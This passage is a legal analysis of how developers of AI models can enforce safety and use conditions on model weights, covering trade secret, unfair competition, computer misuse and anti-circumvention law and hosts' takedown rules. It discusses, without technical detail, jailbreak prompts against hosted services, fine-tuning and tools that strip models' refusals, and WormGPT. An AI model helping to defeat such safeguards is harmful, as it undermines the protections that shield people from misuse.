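US law expressly allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court listed it among the "fair and honest means" of discovering a secret. A patent owner can exclude people who discover the invention on their own, but must publish it and loses the patent after a fixed term. A trade secret need not be published and has no fixed term, but its owner bears the risk that someone will discover it honestly.

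This matters most for models inside products that people buy. If a company sells a phone with a model stored on it, a buyer who extracts the weights hasn't stolen anything under trade secret law. The EU directive also lets people take apart a product that is on public sale, or one they lawfully possess if they have no valid duty to refrain. Imitating a model by studying its answers could also count as reverse engineering, although the imitator ends up with different weights.

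A contract can forbid reverse engineering. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit enforced such a ban in a software license and rejected a preemption defense. Violating the ban is a breach of contract, but it is less clear that it is also trade secret misappropriation. This matters for leaks because only a trade secret claim would reach the next recipient. In the California Supreme Court's 2003 decision in *Bunner*, Justice Moreno argued in a concurring opinion that a company can't use a consumer form contract to make reverse engineering an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, especially against people who never signed the contract. A developer is safer lending or licensing the model to identified businesses under a signed duty of confidence than selling it to the public with an enclosed form license.

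### Conduct and sales outside the United States

Section 1837 extends the US statute to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or company, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. That phrase became important in a case about two-way radios.

Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024) recounts that Hytera, a Chinese company, hired three Motorola engineers who had downloaded thousands of files before leaving, and then sold radios that worked just like Motorola's. The Seventh Circuit held that Hytera's promotion of the radios at US trade shows was the domestic act that the US trade secret statute requires, so the statute could reach all the worldwide sales that the misappropriation had caused. Faegre Drinker (2024) described this as the first appellate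 ruling to apply the statute abroad. The court affirmed a $407 million award for foreign sales, according to Taft's *Federal Court Says Trade Secrets Protections Do Not Stop at the Border*. It refused copyright damages for foreign activity because Motorola hadn't proved an initial infringement in the US, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Explores Copyright and Trade Secret Extraterritoriality* explains.

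Section 1837 was originally part of a criminal statute, and Transnational Litigation Blog's *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (2024) expressed surprise at how easily the Seventh Circuit applied it to civil suits. Hytera (2025) argued similarly when it asked the Supreme Court to review the case, noting that the section refers to an "offense". The Seventh Circuit's decision binds only the federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, though other courts may find it persuasive.

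If a company in Singapore knowingly sells access to stolen weights and advertises to US customers, the developer has a good argument for recovering the company's worldwide profits. If the company has no ties to the US and does nothing there, the US statute doesn't apply. The statute also adds little against a hobbyist abroad who gives the weights away, since there are no profits to recover.

The US International Trade Commission can ban imports made with stolen trade secrets. In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), the Federal Circuit allowed the commission to exclude Chinese railway wheels even though the theft occurred in China. The complainant has to show actual or threatened injury to a US industry, and it gets no damages. A bigger problem for weights is *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), in which the same court held that the commission's power covers physical articles but not electronic transmissions.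 The commission could therefore block imports of robots or servers with a stolen model installed, but not a download of that model.

### China's general rule on unfair competition

Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law requires businesses to act in good faith and follow business ethics. Courts have used it to protect AI models and datasets without requiring the owner to prove secrecy or a contract.

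Douyin launched its cartoon effect on June 15, 2020, and Yiruike added a similar one to its photo app seven weeks later. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court compared the models and, as the blog China IP Law Update reported, found their architecture and the data in their layers nearly identical. Yiruike couldn't show that it had developed its model independently. The court ruled that Douyin's investment had given it a competitive interest in the architecture and parameters, and that Yiruike had violated the industry's business ethics by using them directly. It also found that the two apps competed for the same users. In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court included the case in a set of examples meant to make rulings more consistent, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025).

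Douyin had not published its model for others to use, so *Yinmu v. Shujutang*, a dispute over recorded speech, is a closer parallel to released weights. Shujutang had collected 1,505 hours of spoken Mandarin, and Yinmu offered 200 hours of it as a free download to attract users to its website. The first court treated the recordings as a trade secret. The appeal court disagreed because Shujutang had already told the public where to download those 200 hours and how to train a model on them. 吴 and 郑 (2026), in *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护*, a note from the law firm Han Kun, report that the appeal court still found that Yinmu had violated Article 2 by ignoring the terms of the open-source license, diverting Shujutang's visitors and depriving Shujutang of suggestions for improving the data.

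Wu (2024), in *Data Intellectual Property Registration and Remedies*, reads the case as setting an order for claims over datasets. A court first considers copyright if the data is public and its selection is original, or trade secret law if experts can't readily get the data. It falls back on Article 2 if the data is public but its selection isn't original. If courts treat weights the same way, protection for released weights would usually depend on Article 2.

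*Yinmu* gives a developer a plausible claim against a competitor that ignores the license. If a company hosts released weights without the filter that the license requires and wins customers from the developer by offering fewer restrictions, the developer could argue that the company broke the open-source terms to gain an unfair advantage. The developer would have a much weaker claim against a hospital that breaks a usage condition, or a fraudster who isn't taking its customers. Both Chinese rulings relied on harm to a competitor, so a developer could use Article 2 to enforce a safety condition only when breaking it was also a way of competing.

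Courts may also become more cautious about these claims. According to MLex's *Shanghai judge outlines judicial approach to unfair data practices* (2026), a Shanghai High People's Court judge argued in May 2026 that courts should give more weight to public welfare and not protect competitive interests so strongly that they create "data monopolies". A developer with a real safety reason could also appeal to public welfare, but a defendant would say that the public benefits from open access.

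An amendment to China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 15, 2025, gives developers a more specific rule. Article 13 now forbids businesses to obtain or use others' lawfully held data through fraud, coercion or bypassing technical controls, as Marks & Clerk's *China Amends Anti-Unfair Competition Law* explains. If courts count weights as data, this should cover a company that lies on an access form to get a gated model. The law also now has an extraterritorial provision, Article 40. China IP Law Update's *China's National People's Congress Passes Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) noted that the revision gave no guidance on distillation.

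Chinese trade secret law remains the better choice for a model that is still secret. In December 2025 the Supreme People's Court ruled against a company founded by a rival's former technology chief. According to 吴 and 郑, the rival had spent 17 months developing software that recognizes fingertips, while the new company had a working equivalent in less than two months. The rival showed that the defendants had access to its training code and labeled images, and that the two products behaved alike. The burden of proof then shifted to the defendants, who couldn't show that they had developed their software independently.

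### Japan's rule for data shared with limited recipients

In 2018, Japan added a separate rule to its Unfair Competition Prevention Act for data that a business shares with selected recipients, because useful data is easy to copy and trade secret law doesn't suit data that many customers receive. The rule covers technical or business information that a business accumulates in significant amounts, controls electronically and regularly provides to specified people. Japan's economy ministry, METI, lists trained models as an example of technical information in its *Guidelines on Shared Data with Limited Access* (2019, last updated February 2024), but the guidelines don't bind courts.

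The number of recipients doesn't matter, and "specified people" can include anyone who pays a fee. Requiring an ID and password is normally enough control. An ordinary public release doesn't qualify, because the law excludes data that is the same as information available to the public for free. METI applies this exclusion even if users must accept conditions, such as naming the source.

Free gated releases are harder to classify. METI treats job listings for a website's free subscribers as limited, but treats data that anyone can get for free on request as public. A gate that approves everyone automatically resembles the second example, so a developer that wants protection should review each request. It could also require recipients to contribute their own data in return, since METI doesn't regard that as free.

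A leak seems to weaken the developer's protection less here than under trade secret law. The guidelines describe public data as data that someone has *legally* provided to everyone for free, so a leaked copy doesn't qualify. The developer could therefore still sue people who knowingly downloaded the leak, even after thousands of others had done so.

| Who | What they may be liable for | What the developer must prove |
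|---|---|---|
| An outsider who gets the model by fraud or hacking | Acquiring, using or disclosing it | The dishonest method |
| An approved recipient who passes it on | Disclosing it | A purpose of wrongful gain or of harming the developer |
| An approved recipient who misuses it | Using it | The same purpose, and breach of a duty to manage the model for the developer |
| A later recipient who knew of the wrongdoing on receiving it | Acquiring, using or disclosing it | Actual knowledge |
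| A later recipient who learned of it afterward | Disclosing it, unless a prior purchase or license allows that | Actual knowledge |

A careless recipient isn't liable, since they have no duty to investigate where the data came from. A written warning can establish knowledge if it includes clear evidence and not just an accusation. The developer can seek damages, an injunction and destruction of the copies, but there are no criminal penalties. A developer that gives its model away must also show that the breach harmed or threatened its business interests.

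The rule could stop an approved recipient from posting a model online to make money or to hurt the developer. It is much less useful against someone who breaks a safety condition without sharing the model. A company that licenses a model for its own products normally has no duty to manage it on the developer's behalf, so using it for fraud would break the contract but would not be unfair competition. A Japanese court also has less room to fill this gap than the Beijing court had, because the Japanese statute has no general ban on unfair competition, as the Japan Patent Attorneys Association's *Overview of the Unfair Competition Prevention Act* (2025) explains.

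Vetted researchers are a partial exception. METI accepts that the necessary duty may exist if a licensee must report what it learns from using the data. A developer that gives researchers a model to test for dangerous abilities and requires them to report the results could therefore argue that the researchers hold the model partly on its behalf. If a researcher then used the model for fraud, the developer might have an unfair competition claim as well as a contract claim.

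## Computer misuse and anti-circumvention law

Like trade secret law, computer misuse law can apply to people who never agreed to any terms. But it protects computers from unauthorized access, and someone who runs a downloaded model on their own laptop normally hasn't accessed anything without permission, whatever they do with the model. Computer misuse law therefore matters mainly when someone takes the weights from a server they had no right to enter, or supplies a model as a tool for attacking other people's computers. Anti-circumvention law, which forbids breaking digital locks, does apply to a person's own machine, but only if the lock protects a copyrighted work.

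### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act after *Van Buren*

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) dates from 1986, when only about 2,000 computers were connected to the internet, according to EFF's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025). It was aimed at "the technologically sophisticated criminal who breaks into computerized data files", a phrase quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). The main offense is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. The Act covers almost any computer with an internet connection. It is a criminal statute, but a person who suffers a loss, usually of at least $5,000 within a year, can also sue for damages and an injunction.

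Congress never defined "without authorization", and courts disagreed for years about whether breaking a website's terms was enough. The Supreme Court mostly settled the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database on behalf of a man who had offered him money as part of an FBI sting. His job allowed him to use the database, though not for that purpose. The Court ruled for him 6–3, as *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* recounts. It compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down, meaning that a person either may or may not enter a computer or a particular area of it. Someone who is allowed in doesn't violate the Act by misusing what they find. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract can deny authorization or only a technical barrier can.

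The Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning to public web pages in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit, and continued after LinkedIn told it to stop. The court thought that opening a page anyone can open probably isn't access "without authorization", because nobody needs permission to open it. It was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it didn't finally decide the point. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment.

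An ungated model repository is like the public profiles in *hiQ*, so a letter telling a company to stop downloading new releases probably doesn't make later downloads a computer crime. The letter may still help a contract claim.

### Borrowed credentials

Suppose a developer reviews every request for a gated model and rejects a startup's. An approved researcher then lends the startup's engineer an access token, and the engineer downloads the weights. These facts give the developer its strongest claim under the CFAA. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), former employees of a recruiting firm had used a current employee's password after the firm ended their own access. The employee had shared the password willingly, but the Ninth Circuit upheld Nosal's conviction because only the firm could give permission.

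Some cases of token sharing are less clear. *Norms of Computer Trespass*, a law review essay, argues that authorization depends on shared understandings of which kinds of access are intrusive. On that approach, an assistant who fetches the file for the researcher is in a much better legal position than a startup the developer had rejected.

It is also unclear whether someone violates the CFAA by opening an account under a false name if the gate approves it automatically. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) quotes guidance that there is no violation if a person uses valid credentials "issued to you", which would cover this user. But hiQ, in its settlement, accepted CFAA liability for using fake accounts to reach pages behind LinkedIn's login. The settlement doesn't bind any court, but a developer's lawyer would cite it.

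The server usually belongs to a host such as Hugging Face, but the developer may still be able to sue, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004) that people other than the computer's owner can sue under the Act. The loss requirement is a bigger obstacle. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court described loss in terms of technological harm, such as corrupted files. The cost of finding out who used the token may count, but the harm a fraudster later does with the model doesn't. The developer could ask for an order to delete the weights, but only the people responsible for the intrusion would be liable, not a stranger who received a copy from the startup and never accessed the server.

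Distance is less of an obstacle, because the Act applies to people abroad who break into US servers and to foreign computers if their use affects US commerce. It also prohibits trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud, which could apply to someone who sells approved accounts.

### Breaking the terms after a lawful download

If a user downloads the model with permission and then breaks a safety condition, *Van Buren* is close to a complete defense, because the user was allowed to access the files and everything after that happened on their own machine. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* quotes the same guidance as stating that "research that only accesses your own devices does not violate the CFAA", a principle that isn't limited to research.

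A user who uses the model to hack a hospital's computers violates the Act, because the user does not own them. The government can prosecute and the hospital can sue, regardless of the developer's license. Henderson and Lemley point out that the hacking is the violation, and that using an AI to do it is not a separate one.

California's broader computer crime statute covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and "without permission" takes, copies or makes use of data from it. A developer might argue that using weights for a forbidden purpose is use without permission. The Ninth Circuit read the statute more narrowly in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018). Rimini was generally allowed to download Oracle's files but did so with automated tools that Oracle's terms banned, and the court held that this wasn't a violation. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that invited the public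 to download its model, and the developer would also face a preemption defense. Trespass to chattels, an older state-law claim, is no better, because the California Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that it requires harm to the computer itself.

### Whether a safeguard counts as a gate

It is harder to argue that users violate the CFAA when they defeat a model's safeguards. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024), in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, start from the passage in *Van Buren* about "areas within" a computer system that a user has no right to enter, such as files, folders or databases. A service like ChatGPT checks users' requests, adds hidden instructions and checks the answers. If those safeguards close off part of the system, a person who writes a prompt to defeat them may be obtaining information from an off-limits area. Albert and colleagues conclude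 that "a reasonable case can be made" that this violates the CFAA, even if the person is testing security in good faith. They accept that courts could read the Act more narrowly, partly because a language model has no obvious equivalent of a restricted folder.

They do not recommend this result and want Congress to protect good-faith researchers. Until it does, they see two reasons to worry. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting such researchers, but it can change that policy at any time. OpenAI also told a court in 2024 that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT by using deceptive prompts.

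Henderson and Lemley reply that it is a stretch to call this hacking, because the user has only asked a question and received an answer, without breaking a password or a code restriction. They consider the argument for hacking even weaker for released weights, even when the user has to retrain the model to remove its safeguards, because the developer has already handed over the whole model. Researchers can even inspect which weights are responsible for safe and unsafe behavior. They reach the same conclusion about a user who removes an image generator's filter on sexual content and makes intimate images of real people, because that user has misused something already in their possession.

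A court could reasonably go either way on hosted models. For a local copy, Henderson and Lemley are right, and there is a simpler reason than the ones they give. The Act requires unauthorized access to a *computer*. Even if a trained refusal were a gate, the permission that counts would be the computer owner's, and the owner is the user. Albert and colleagues are writing about services that run on someone else's machines, so their argument doesn't carry over to a model on the user's own computer. The answer could differ if an employee altered a model on a hospital's server without permission, but then the hospital would be the victim.

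In the UK, the basic offense in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 is unauthorized access to programs or data held in a computer. This wording gives a developer a slightly stronger argument, since the developer could claim to control access to the data. But a developer that publishes a model has consented to people opening the file. The Act also creates only criminal offenses, so the developer would have to persuade prosecutors to act.

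### Supplying a model as a tool for computer crime

Distributing an altered model can be a crime even if the distributor never enters anyone else's computer. The UK added such an offense to its Computer Misuse Act as section 3A. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to have one, and so does EU Directive 2013/40.

| Instrument | Which tools | What the supplier must intend or believe |
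|---|---|---|
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any "article", including a program or data | That people will use it to commit or assist a computer misuse offense; for supplying it, a belief that this is *likely* is enough |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Devices and programs "designed or adapted primarily" for computer offenses, and passwords | Intent that someone use it to commit one |
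| EU Directive 2013/40, Article 7 | Programs "designed or adapted primarily" for computer offenses, and passwords | Intent that someone use it to commit one |

All three provisions should cover a seller who trains a released model to write attack code and advertises it on a criminal forum. The training shows what the seller adapted the model for, and the advertisement is good evidence of intent. In 2023 a seller offered WormGPT, a chatbot apparently built on the released model GPT-J, in roughly this way. A defendant under the treaty or the directive could argue, however, that weights are data and not a "program". The UK offense avoids that argument because an "article" can be data.

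A hobbyist who removes a general-purpose model's refusals and posts it for anyone to use is probably safe under the convention and the directive. People will mostly use the model for ordinary tasks, so it isn't primarily a tool for computer crime, and the hobbyist may not want anyone to commit one. Article 6 also excludes tools that people make or share for authorized testing or to protect a system.

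The UK's belief test is more dangerous for the hobbyist. If ten thousand people download a model that will help with an attack, at least one of them is likely to use it for that, and the hobbyist probably knows it. But the same reasoning would apply to a developer that publishes a model with strong hacking abilities, or to anyone who shares an ordinary security tool. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance deals with this by telling prosecutors to consider whether an article has widespread legitimate uses, and whether the supplier gave it to vetted professionals or posted it openly. An altered general-purpose model has many legitimate uses, which weighs against prosecution, but the hobbyist posted it openly, which weighs in favour. A prosecution seems unlikely without evidence that the hobbyist had criminal users in mind.

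Peers have proposed an amendment calling for a review of whether UK security researchers need a statutory defense. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in September that a House of Lords committee had one sitting left and had not yet reached the amendment. The amendment concerned section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, so it would not necessarily help a researcher charged with supplying tools.

These offenses enforce very few safety conditions. They cover attacks on computers, so a model altered to help with fraud, harassment or weapons would usually fall outside them. Breaking the developer's license isn't an element of any of them. The developer can't bring the case itself, but it can report the distributor and hand over evidence, such as the advertisement and a comparison of the two models.

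### Jurisdiction and extradition under the treaties

Article 22 of the Budapest Convention requires each member to establish jurisdiction over offenses committed on its territory. It also covers a member's own nationals abroad if the conduct is a crime where it happened or happened outside any country's territory, though members can opt out of this part. Article 12 of the EU directive also covers territory and nationals, and it treats an offense as committed on a country's territory if either the offender or the attacked system is there. If someone in France uploads a criminal tool, France has jurisdiction. A country where people download it could argue that the supply happened there too.

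For extradition, Article 24 of the convention requires that both countries punish the conduct with a maximum of at least one year in prison. Members that need a treaty before they can extradite may use the convention as that treaty. A country that refuses to extradite someone solely because they are its national must, if asked, submit the case to its own prosecutors. The directive has no extradition rules, and EU countries use the European arrest warrant among themselves.

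The requirement that both countries punish the conduct limits the broadest offense most. A British prosecutor who relies only on the hobbyist's belief that misuse was likely may find that the hobbyist's country requires intent. The United States, which joined the convention in 2006, reserved the right not to apply Article 6 to tools designed to damage data or disrupt systems. An American supplier could still be liable for conspiracy or for aiding an attack, but prosecutors would then have to connect the supplier more closely to a particular crime.

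China, Russia and India are not members of the Budapest Convention. The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime has a similar offense and could cover more countries, but it takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it. According to an April 2026 issue of *Policy Pulse*, 32 Budapest members had signed it, and it remains open for signature until December 31, 2026.

### Digital locks and copyrighted works

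Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act would be useful to a developer if it applied. It prohibits bypassing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools for doing so. The developer would not have to show that the defendant had accepted a license. A court can order the defendant to stop and can award $200 to $2,500 for each act or tool without proof of loss.

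Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects only works that copyright protects, and model weights probably aren't among them. Ordinary released weights also have no technical measure controlling access to them. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), the Sixth Circuit held that a check built into a printer didn't control access to the printer's software, because anyone who owned the printer could read the software directly. Anyone who downloads a model can likewise read all of its weights, even if the model refuses some requests.

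A developer could try to rely on other people's copyrighted works. Developers train models to refuse to recite books they have memorized, and that refusal might count as a lock on those books. Henderson and Lemley think this argument would fail because such safeguards are easy to bypass by accident and don't work like an access control. The statute also requires a lock to operate "with the authority of the copyright owner", which writers whose books ended up in the model usually haven't given the developer. Safety refusals, such as refusing to explain how to attack a power station, don't protect those books anyway.

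The US Copyright Office considered model safeguards in 2024, during the review of requests for exemptions from section 1201 that it holds every three years. Researchers had asked for an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, supported an exemption, but the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against it. She found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their online platforms, not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Library of Congress (2024) adopted her recommendations, effective October 28, 2024.

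Researchers did not get the exemption, but the Copyright Office gave reasons to think they didn't need it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that, in the Office's view, using prompts to get past a model's guardrails does not by itself violate section 1201. Henderson and Lemley read the Office as taking the same position on fine-tuning that avoids the guardrails. The Office's view doesn't bind courts, but a developer suing under section 1201 would have to explain why it was wrong.

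### Whether encryption would change the answer

Encrypting the weights would give the developer a real access control, unlike a trained refusal, because nobody could open the file without a key. But section 1201 would still apply only if the encrypted file contained a copyrighted work, so breaking the encryption on a file that contained only weights probably wouldn't violate it.

A developer could put its inference software, which copyright does protect, in the same encrypted package as the weights. Anyone who broke in to get the weights would also gain access to the software. Courts disagree about whether that is enough for a claim under section 1201. The Federal Circuit held in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage door openers, that the access must have a reasonable connection to copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* and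 upheld part of Blizzard's section 1201 claim, even though the players' use of bots didn't infringe copyright. The developer therefore has a plausible claim in California. A judge may be less sympathetic if the software is trivial and seems included only to bring the weights under the statute.

Encryption would also remove much of what makes released weights useful, since users couldn't freely inspect or change them. And once one person publishes a decrypted copy, anyone who downloads it has no encryption to bypass.

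The EU's 2001 copyright directive protects digital locks on copyrighted works and on databases covered by the separate database right. If a court accepted that model weights qualify for the database right, which is doubtful, breaking their encryption could be unlawful even if copyright does not protect them.

The next US review of exemptions is under way but has not yet changed how the law treats model safeguards. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) explains that on October 28, 2026 the Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will consider afresh. The renewals should therefore include the exemption for good-faith security research on computer programs, which would help researchers who have to break a lock on inference software. The Office grouped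 the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' comments are due on December 7, 2026 and opponents' on February 22, 2027. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. They will excuse only the act of bypassing a lock, so a researcher who also publishes a tool for doing it will need a different defense.

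## Conditions imposed by hosts and cloud providers

In the earlier example, neither the re-uploader nor the startup had a contract with the developer, so the developer couldn't sue them for breaking its license. But both depend on someone else's computers. The re-uploader posted the weights through an account on a model-sharing site, and the startup probably rents the servers that run its app. Each host has a contract with the account holder, and because it controls the hardware, it can delete a file or suspend an account without going to court.

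A developer can therefore complain to the host. The host can rely on its own terms, so it doesn't need to show that anyone accepted the developer's license or that copyright protects weights. An account holder who objects has to sue the host, and the terms make that unattractive. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) lets the company remove content "at our sole discretion" if it has a concern, and close accounts with or without cause. The document also generally limits users of free services to recovering $50. The removal clause was still there in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms.

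The host's power ends at its own computers. Deleting a file from a website leaves every downloaded copy where it is.

### The rules at five hosts

| Host | Bans most relevant to safety conditions | Best ground for a developer's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Sexual content made without consent, harassment, malicious code | A banned use, or a missing license notice |
| GitHub | Direct support for active cyberattacks, tools designed to fake intimate images | A banned use, or copyright in code |
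| Civitai | Models of real people, since May 2025 | A banned model |
| ModelScope | Content that Chinese law prohibits | Violation of the developer's civil rights or interests |
| Amazon Web Services | Illegal or fraudulent use, attacks on computers, encouraging serious harm | A banned use |

None of these hosts commits to enforcing a developer's use restrictions in general. Hugging Face's terms come closest. When content carries notice of a "reasonable and customary license", it is meant to stay under that license, and neither Hugging Face nor the user may remove the reference to it. Someone who removes Llama's license and re-uploads the model therefore breaches their agreement with Hugging Face, even if they have no agreement with Meta.

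Under the same terms, anyone who makes a repository public grants every other user a "perpetual, irrevocable" permission to use and modify the content through the site. A user could argue that this permission overrides the developer's safety conditions. The developer would reply that its own license governs, but the user might then say that a license with a list of banned uses isn't "customary". That argument should fail, since about a fifth of the most-downloaded models have licenses with such a list. A developer can avoid the dispute by stating on the gate page that its license prevails over the site's general permission.

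Hugging Face's separate content policy directly addresses harmful models. Its restricted categories include sexual content "created without explicit consent", according to the extract in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes another category, content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Uploaders must also take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that people will use their content to make child abuse or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. These rules overlap with many safety conditions but leave gaps. For example, they contain no obvious counterpart to a license's ban on military use.

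Users can report a repository by clicking a button, which opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page. Because that discussion tells everyone where to find the file, a developer whose weights have leaked should email the company instead. Hugging Face also scans uploads for malicious code through a partner, Protect AI, as Australia's online safety regulator notes in eSafety's *Hugging Face*. The scan looks for code that could harm the computer opening the file, and doesn't test what the model can help people do. An uploader who disagrees with a removal can complain to the company, which promises in the policy quoted by ConductAtlas (2026) to take part in good faith in out-of-court settlement under EU law.

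GitHub mostly holds code and download scripts, because it limits the size of files. It permits security research that attackers could also use, so a program doesn't break its rules just because it can find software flaws. Anyone can report a project, and GitHub also lets people appeal when its staff decide not to act, which helps a developer whose complaint has failed.

Civitai specializes in image models, many of them small add-on files that teach an image generator to draw a particular person or style. Uploaders can state permissions, such as whether others may sell the images, but the site's moderators mainly apply its own rules. Users can report models to the moderators.

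Chinese law requires hosts such as ModelScope, Alibaba's equivalent of Hugging Face, to stop the spread of prohibited content, which includes a good deal of political speech, and to check the real identities of people who publish. China's Civil Code also has a notice procedure that isn't limited to copyright. If a user violates someone's civil rights or interests, that person can notify the host, which must pass on the notice and take necessary measures. The user can reply with evidence that they did nothing wrong, and the host must then lift the measures unless the complainant sues or goes to the authorities within a reasonable time. A developer with an unfair competition claim like Douyin's could try this procedure against a competitor. It would be harder to use against a hobbyist because the underlying claim would be harder to make.

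Cloud providers treat the models they offer differently from the models customers bring. A customer who runs Llama through Bedrock, Amazon's service for ready-made models, has to accept Meta's license. If the customer loads its own copy onto a rented server, Amazon doesn't check the license and normally doesn't look at the files. It can still suspend the account immediately if the use creates a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability. Anyone can report abuse, but they need evidence that is visible from outside, such as the network address an attack came from. (US export rules may separately limit which customers a cloud provider can serve.)

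### Meta's takedown notices over LLaMA

Hugging Face's public log, *Takedown notices*, dates Meta's notice about the leaked first LLaMA model March 6, 2023, three days after the link appeared on 4chan. By then people were already sharing the model through torrents, according to CyberScoop. A torrent lets users download pieces of a file from each other, so there is no central host to send a notice to.

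Two weeks later, a company acting for Meta sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) about llama-dl, a repository with a script for downloading the weights. The notice, which GitHub published, asserted that Meta owned the copyright or some other exclusive right in LLaMA, but didn't explain why weights would qualify (Meta, 2023). Based on a "representative number" of copies of the repository, it also alleged that most copies infringed to the same extent. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

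The user behind llama-dl sent a counter-notice arguing that copyright didn't protect the material. GitHub restored it, and by early 2024 Meta didn't appear to have taken further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. US senators were still complaining of the model's "unrestrained availability" in a June 2023 letter to Meta.

A host that follows the DMCA's procedure isn't liable for copyright infringement by its users, as GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains, so it usually removes material before the dispute is resolved. But if the uploader sends a valid counter-notice, the host has to restore the material unless the complainant sues. Hugging Face gives complainants 14 US business days to do so, according to the policy text in ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*. A developer would first have to try to register the weights with the Copyright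 Office, which would expose the weakness of its copyright claim. An uploader who understands this can send a counter-notice, expecting that the developer won't sue.

Some uploaders won't want to file a counter-notice, because it must include their name and address and their consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court. Someone who posted stolen weights anonymously may prefer to lose the file. A takedown notice therefore works better against anonymous uploaders than against an open-source project that believes it is in the right.

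The developer also takes a small risk, because US law allows damages against anyone who knowingly misrepresents in a notice that material is infringing. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the sender honestly believed the claim, so a developer with an arguable theory is probably safe. But an internal memo concluding that copyright doesn't protect its weights could be used as evidence that the developer didn't believe its claim.

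Hugging Face's log lists only 15 notices between June 2022 and July 2024, and some of them show how poorly the procedure suits disputes over models. In October 2022, Stability AI objected when its collaborator Runway published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion. Hugging Face marked the page as disputed and left it up, and Stability withdrew its objection after Runway said it had the right to publish. Three other notices came from a requester listed as so-vits-svc, the name of a voice-cloning program. They concerned files named after Xi Jinping or Winnie the Pooh, a nickname that Xi's critics use for him. The log doesn't give the outcomes, but someone may have been using copyright to suppress satire.

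More recently, Meta seems to have approached an uploader directly. In May 2026 it sent a legal notice to Heretic, a project that makes software for removing models' refusals, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. The project removed its altered Llama models from every repository it controlled, without any host or court having to make a decision. Other people had used the same software, though, and the project couldn't remove their copies.

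### Removals under the hosts' own rules

In June 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is known for racist abuse. He had also used the model to post thousands of messages on the board through bots, without disclosing that they were bots. After researchers protested, Hugging Face restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads.

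Kilcher had started from GPT-J, whose Apache license imposes no safety conditions, so nobody could have sued him under the license. Hugging Face didn't need a license to act and could decide within days. But people had already downloaded the model, and copies remained available through torrents and the Internet Archive.

A year later, Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) explained the company's approach more fully. It made consent a central value, including consent to how a model represents a person. The company also preferred to let users and repository authors resolve conflicts together, "intervening only when necessary".

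Civitai's ban on models of real people tested that policy. The site had already forbidden sexual images of real people but had allowed models that could produce them. In May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, it announced that it would remove the models too, after giving uploaders a short time to save them. Users had started organizing an archive on Discord earlier that month. They copied the models to Hugging Face, where 404 Media later found about 5,000 such models, as it reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

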